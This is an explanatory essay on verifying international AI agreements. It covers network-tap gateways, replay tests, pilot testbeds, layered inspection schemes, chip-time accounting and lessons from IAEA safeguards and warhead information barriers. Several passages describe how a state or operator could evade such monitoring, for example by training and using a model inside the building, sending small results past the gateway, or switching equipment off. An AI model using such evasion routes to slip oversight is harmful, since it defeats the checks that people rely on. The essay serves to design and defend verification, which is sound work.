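The simulation of the gateway ran at about 39 megabits a second. By the paper's estimate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs sends out about 320 gigabits a second, roughly 8,000 times as much. But most of the parts already exist in high-speed versions. The German stock exchange in Frankfurt copies and timestamps its network traffic with 60 commercial devices built on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the buyer can configure after manufacture. Researchers at Rice University have built a device that cleans traffic on a fast link, but its design relies on one party trusting it.

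According to the gateway paper, a demonstration would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, plus fairly cheap materials. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, puts the initial cost of devices at the boundary below 0.01% of the data centre's cost, which would be less than $500,000 for a $5 billion data centre. Storing the records could cost far more than the devices that hash them.

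Two pilots are under way. The engineering firm Amodo is building one on a rack of Nvidia H200s, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. The pilot combines network taps, which copy the traffic on a link, with the DiFR replay test. The other is a test site at a European research institute, with 16 H100s in two servers. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project in which the institute's team will attack the equipment. Lucid will not see the test plan in advance, and the results will be public even if the equipment fails.

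Lucid's first set-up tests different methods from the gateway's. It relies partly on signed reports from the chips and records network measurements instead of the full traffic. Lucid says that this is not good enough for a treaty, and that nobody has worked out how to scale from two servers to 100,000 accelerators. It also cites Amodo's progress survey, which rates the installation of taps, the security of replay servers and physical security as "not on track". Cankaya's hope of deploying a system within weeks or months therefore looks optimistic, even if the parts are on sale.

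### Where the gateway fits

Several broader schemes include something like the gateway. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check compliance by itself. The first uses security features in the chips, such as attestation, the second uses network taps between chips, and the third uses sensors that measure quantities such as power. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

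Six independent layers, each with an even chance of catching a violation, would together catch it 98% of the time. The real layers are less independent, because a government that can frighten whistleblowers into silence can probably also coach the staff whom inspectors interview. But the layers do not all fail for the same reasons. A flaw in a chip, for example, would not affect a whistleblower. The layers that rely on people could also start soonest, while Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

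*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues in an Oxford-led group, makes harsher assumptions than Baker and colleagues, who consider only work that uses thousands of chips for months. It assumes that developers will be able to spread training over many small data centres, that better algorithms will quickly reduce the computing needed, and that agreements may have to cover secret military uses. If these assumptions are right, Baker and colleagues' limit would exclude a lot of the work that an agreement needs to cover.

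Harack and colleagues propose two ways of producing commitments, one with the chips' own security features and one with network devices, and would run both together for extra assurance. They think engineers could develop and deploy the network devices after as little as several months of focused work, but new features inside AI chips would take years to spread. They judge that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing but could after five years of serious effort.

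They would replay the records in a neutral data centre that both sides had built and inspected. The operator would send its data there encrypted, and the centre would delete it after the check. This needs fewer secure sites than Cankaya's plan, which puts one in every monitored data centre, but the model's weights would have to leave the operator's data centre. A state that regards its best model as a military secret would probably prefer Cankaya's plan, even if it had to pay for more guards.

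*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an earlier MIRI report by Scher and Thiergart (2024), puts more weight on inspectors. Inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in, while most of the technical methods would need years of research first. Scher and Thiergart argue that more physical access can often make up for missing technology.

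| | Baker and colleagues | Harack and colleagues | Scher and Thiergart | Cankaya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main assumption | Only very large uses of AI chips matter | Small sites and military uses matter too | Governments strongly want an agreement | Both sides are hostile states that want to avoid being caught |
| Where replay happens | Small clusters that both sides secure | Neutral data centre | Data centre that both sides trust | Inside the operator's data centre |
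| Undeclared sites | Intelligence, whistleblowers, interviews | Intelligence and data on power supply | Tracking chips from the factory | No method proposed |
| Hidden work inside a known site | Taps between chips, power sensors | Taps around groups of chips, signed reports | Accounting for chip time, limits on connections | Memory checks, accounting for resources |

### Work that never leaves the building

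The gateway is meant to stop the results of hidden work from leaving the data centre, but it does not stop the work itself. An operator could train a forbidden model and use it inside the same building. The answer to an important research question might also fit on one page, which could be small enough to get past the gateway.

One way to limit this is to account for all the chips' time. The accounting would have to be very precise, because 2% of the time on the same 100,000 GPUs would be enough to reach MIRI's limit in less than six days. Such precision is hard to achieve because chips stand idle or break down even when the operator is honest.

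Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting the connections as well. A group of 128 chips could have fast internal links but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry text answers, but it would be too slow for the group to train a large model efficiently with other groups. An inspector could check the cables without seeing any code. The restriction would also rule out permitted training on that scale, so it suits data centres that only run finished models.

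Taps could also go on the links inside the data centre. Cankaya estimates that this would cost between 0.2% and 1.5% of the data centre's total cost, or $10 million to $75 million in the $5 billion example. The taps would probably have to sample the traffic instead of copying it all. Splitters don't work on the copper cables that connect chips within a rack, so tapping those would require help from the manufacturers of switches or other network chips.

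The verifier could also fill a machine's memory with random data and then ask for the contents of random places, with a deadline too short for the machine to fetch them from elsewhere. A machine that answered correctly in time would have no room left for a secret model. Cankaya estimates that the test takes tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers and hours for their drives. Nobody has yet shown that such a test can tell one server's memory from another's over a network.

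### Sites that nobody declared

A gateway does not help with a data centre that the verifier does not know about, and the gateway paper leaves that problem to other work. Harack and colleagues would look for hidden sites using satellite images, intelligence and electricity grid data. A large AI data centre uses as much power as a town, so it is hard to hide from anyone who knows where the power goes. But states treat detailed grid maps as sensitive, and a developer could make detection harder by spreading the work over many small sites.

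Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings. Only a few factories make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could count the chips as they are made and track them from then on. This works best for new chips. If smuggling has been on the scale that Epoch AI estimates, a treaty would start with a large number of chips whose location outsiders do not know.

### What nuclear inspectors already do

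There is a precedent in arms control for checking what leaves a site. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years. They could examine anything leaving it that was large enough to hold a banned missile, but had no general right to inspect the inside. Guards at a data centre would have to search people as well as vehicles, because a one-terabyte model fits on a pocket-sized drive, whereas a missile stage needs a railway wagon.

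The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, leaves equipment in their plants between visits. Its traditional seal is a small metal cap that closes over the ends of a wire. The agency photographs unique marks inside the cap before using it and checks them against the photographs when the seal comes back. A newer seal sends light around a loop of optical fibre and records when anyone opens the loop. Cameras and radiation detectors also run unattended. At reactors that refuel while operating, for example, detectors count the fuel bundles as they leave the core.

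Data centres could use many of these measures, including tamper-evident cases, signed recordings and surprise visits. The seals would be harder to adapt because they suit containers that stay closed for months or years, while AI racks need frequent repairs.

The host can also switch the monitoring equipment off. In June 2022 Iran removed 27 of the IAEA's cameras. The agency knew immediately, but no later visit could fully establish what had happened while they were gone. Interrupting a gateway for a week, for example, would leave the same kind of gap. The operator could hand over its stored records for that week, but without hashes from the same period the verifier could not tell whether the records were complete.

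Nuclear inspectors have the advantage of knowing roughly how much material a bomb needs, which the IAEA puts at 8 kilograms of plutonium. If a store has 200 containers with a kilogram in each, a state would have to empty eight of them to get that much, and an inspector who measured 50 at random would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one of the emptied containers. The limit of 10²⁴ operations is meant to be an equivalent for AI, but it would have to fall as developers found more efficient ways to train models.

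Stolen plutonium is missing from the store, but a model can be copied without removing the original. Nuclear work also leaves physical traces of a kind that training a forbidden model does not leave on a GPU. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site that the IAEA had been inspecting. The agency later gained wider access and began wiping surfaces with cloths to look for particles of uranium and plutonium.

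### Information barriers

Warhead inspection is the closest match to the problem of secret weights. An inspector wants to confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead, but the radiation measurements needed could also reveal the design. An information barrier is a detector and computer in a closed box that make the measurement and show only a yes or a no. Cankaya cites two American systems. CIVET used simple hardware that both sides could inspect fully and software that they developed together. TRIS used custom hardware built only to compare a simplified radiation measurement with a stored one.

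Cankaya's secure facility borrows the short answer from warhead inspection, but not the shared computer. He writes that after three decades of work, researchers have not managed to build electronics that both sides can trust, apart from extremely simple chips. A team at Princeton built an information barrier around the 6502, a processor from 1975, reasoning that nobody would have planted a back door for warhead inspectors in a chip that old. A 6502 can evaluate a radiation measurement, but it cannot replay a language model's computation. Cankaya therefore proposes using several modern clusters and requiring their results to agree, so that no single cluster needs everyone's trust.

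TRIS also needs a reference measurement from an object that both sides accept as a real warhead. If the host supplies a fake for the reference, later fakes will match it. In a data centre, the reference would be the hash of an approved model, and the two states would first have to agree on which model the hash belongs to.
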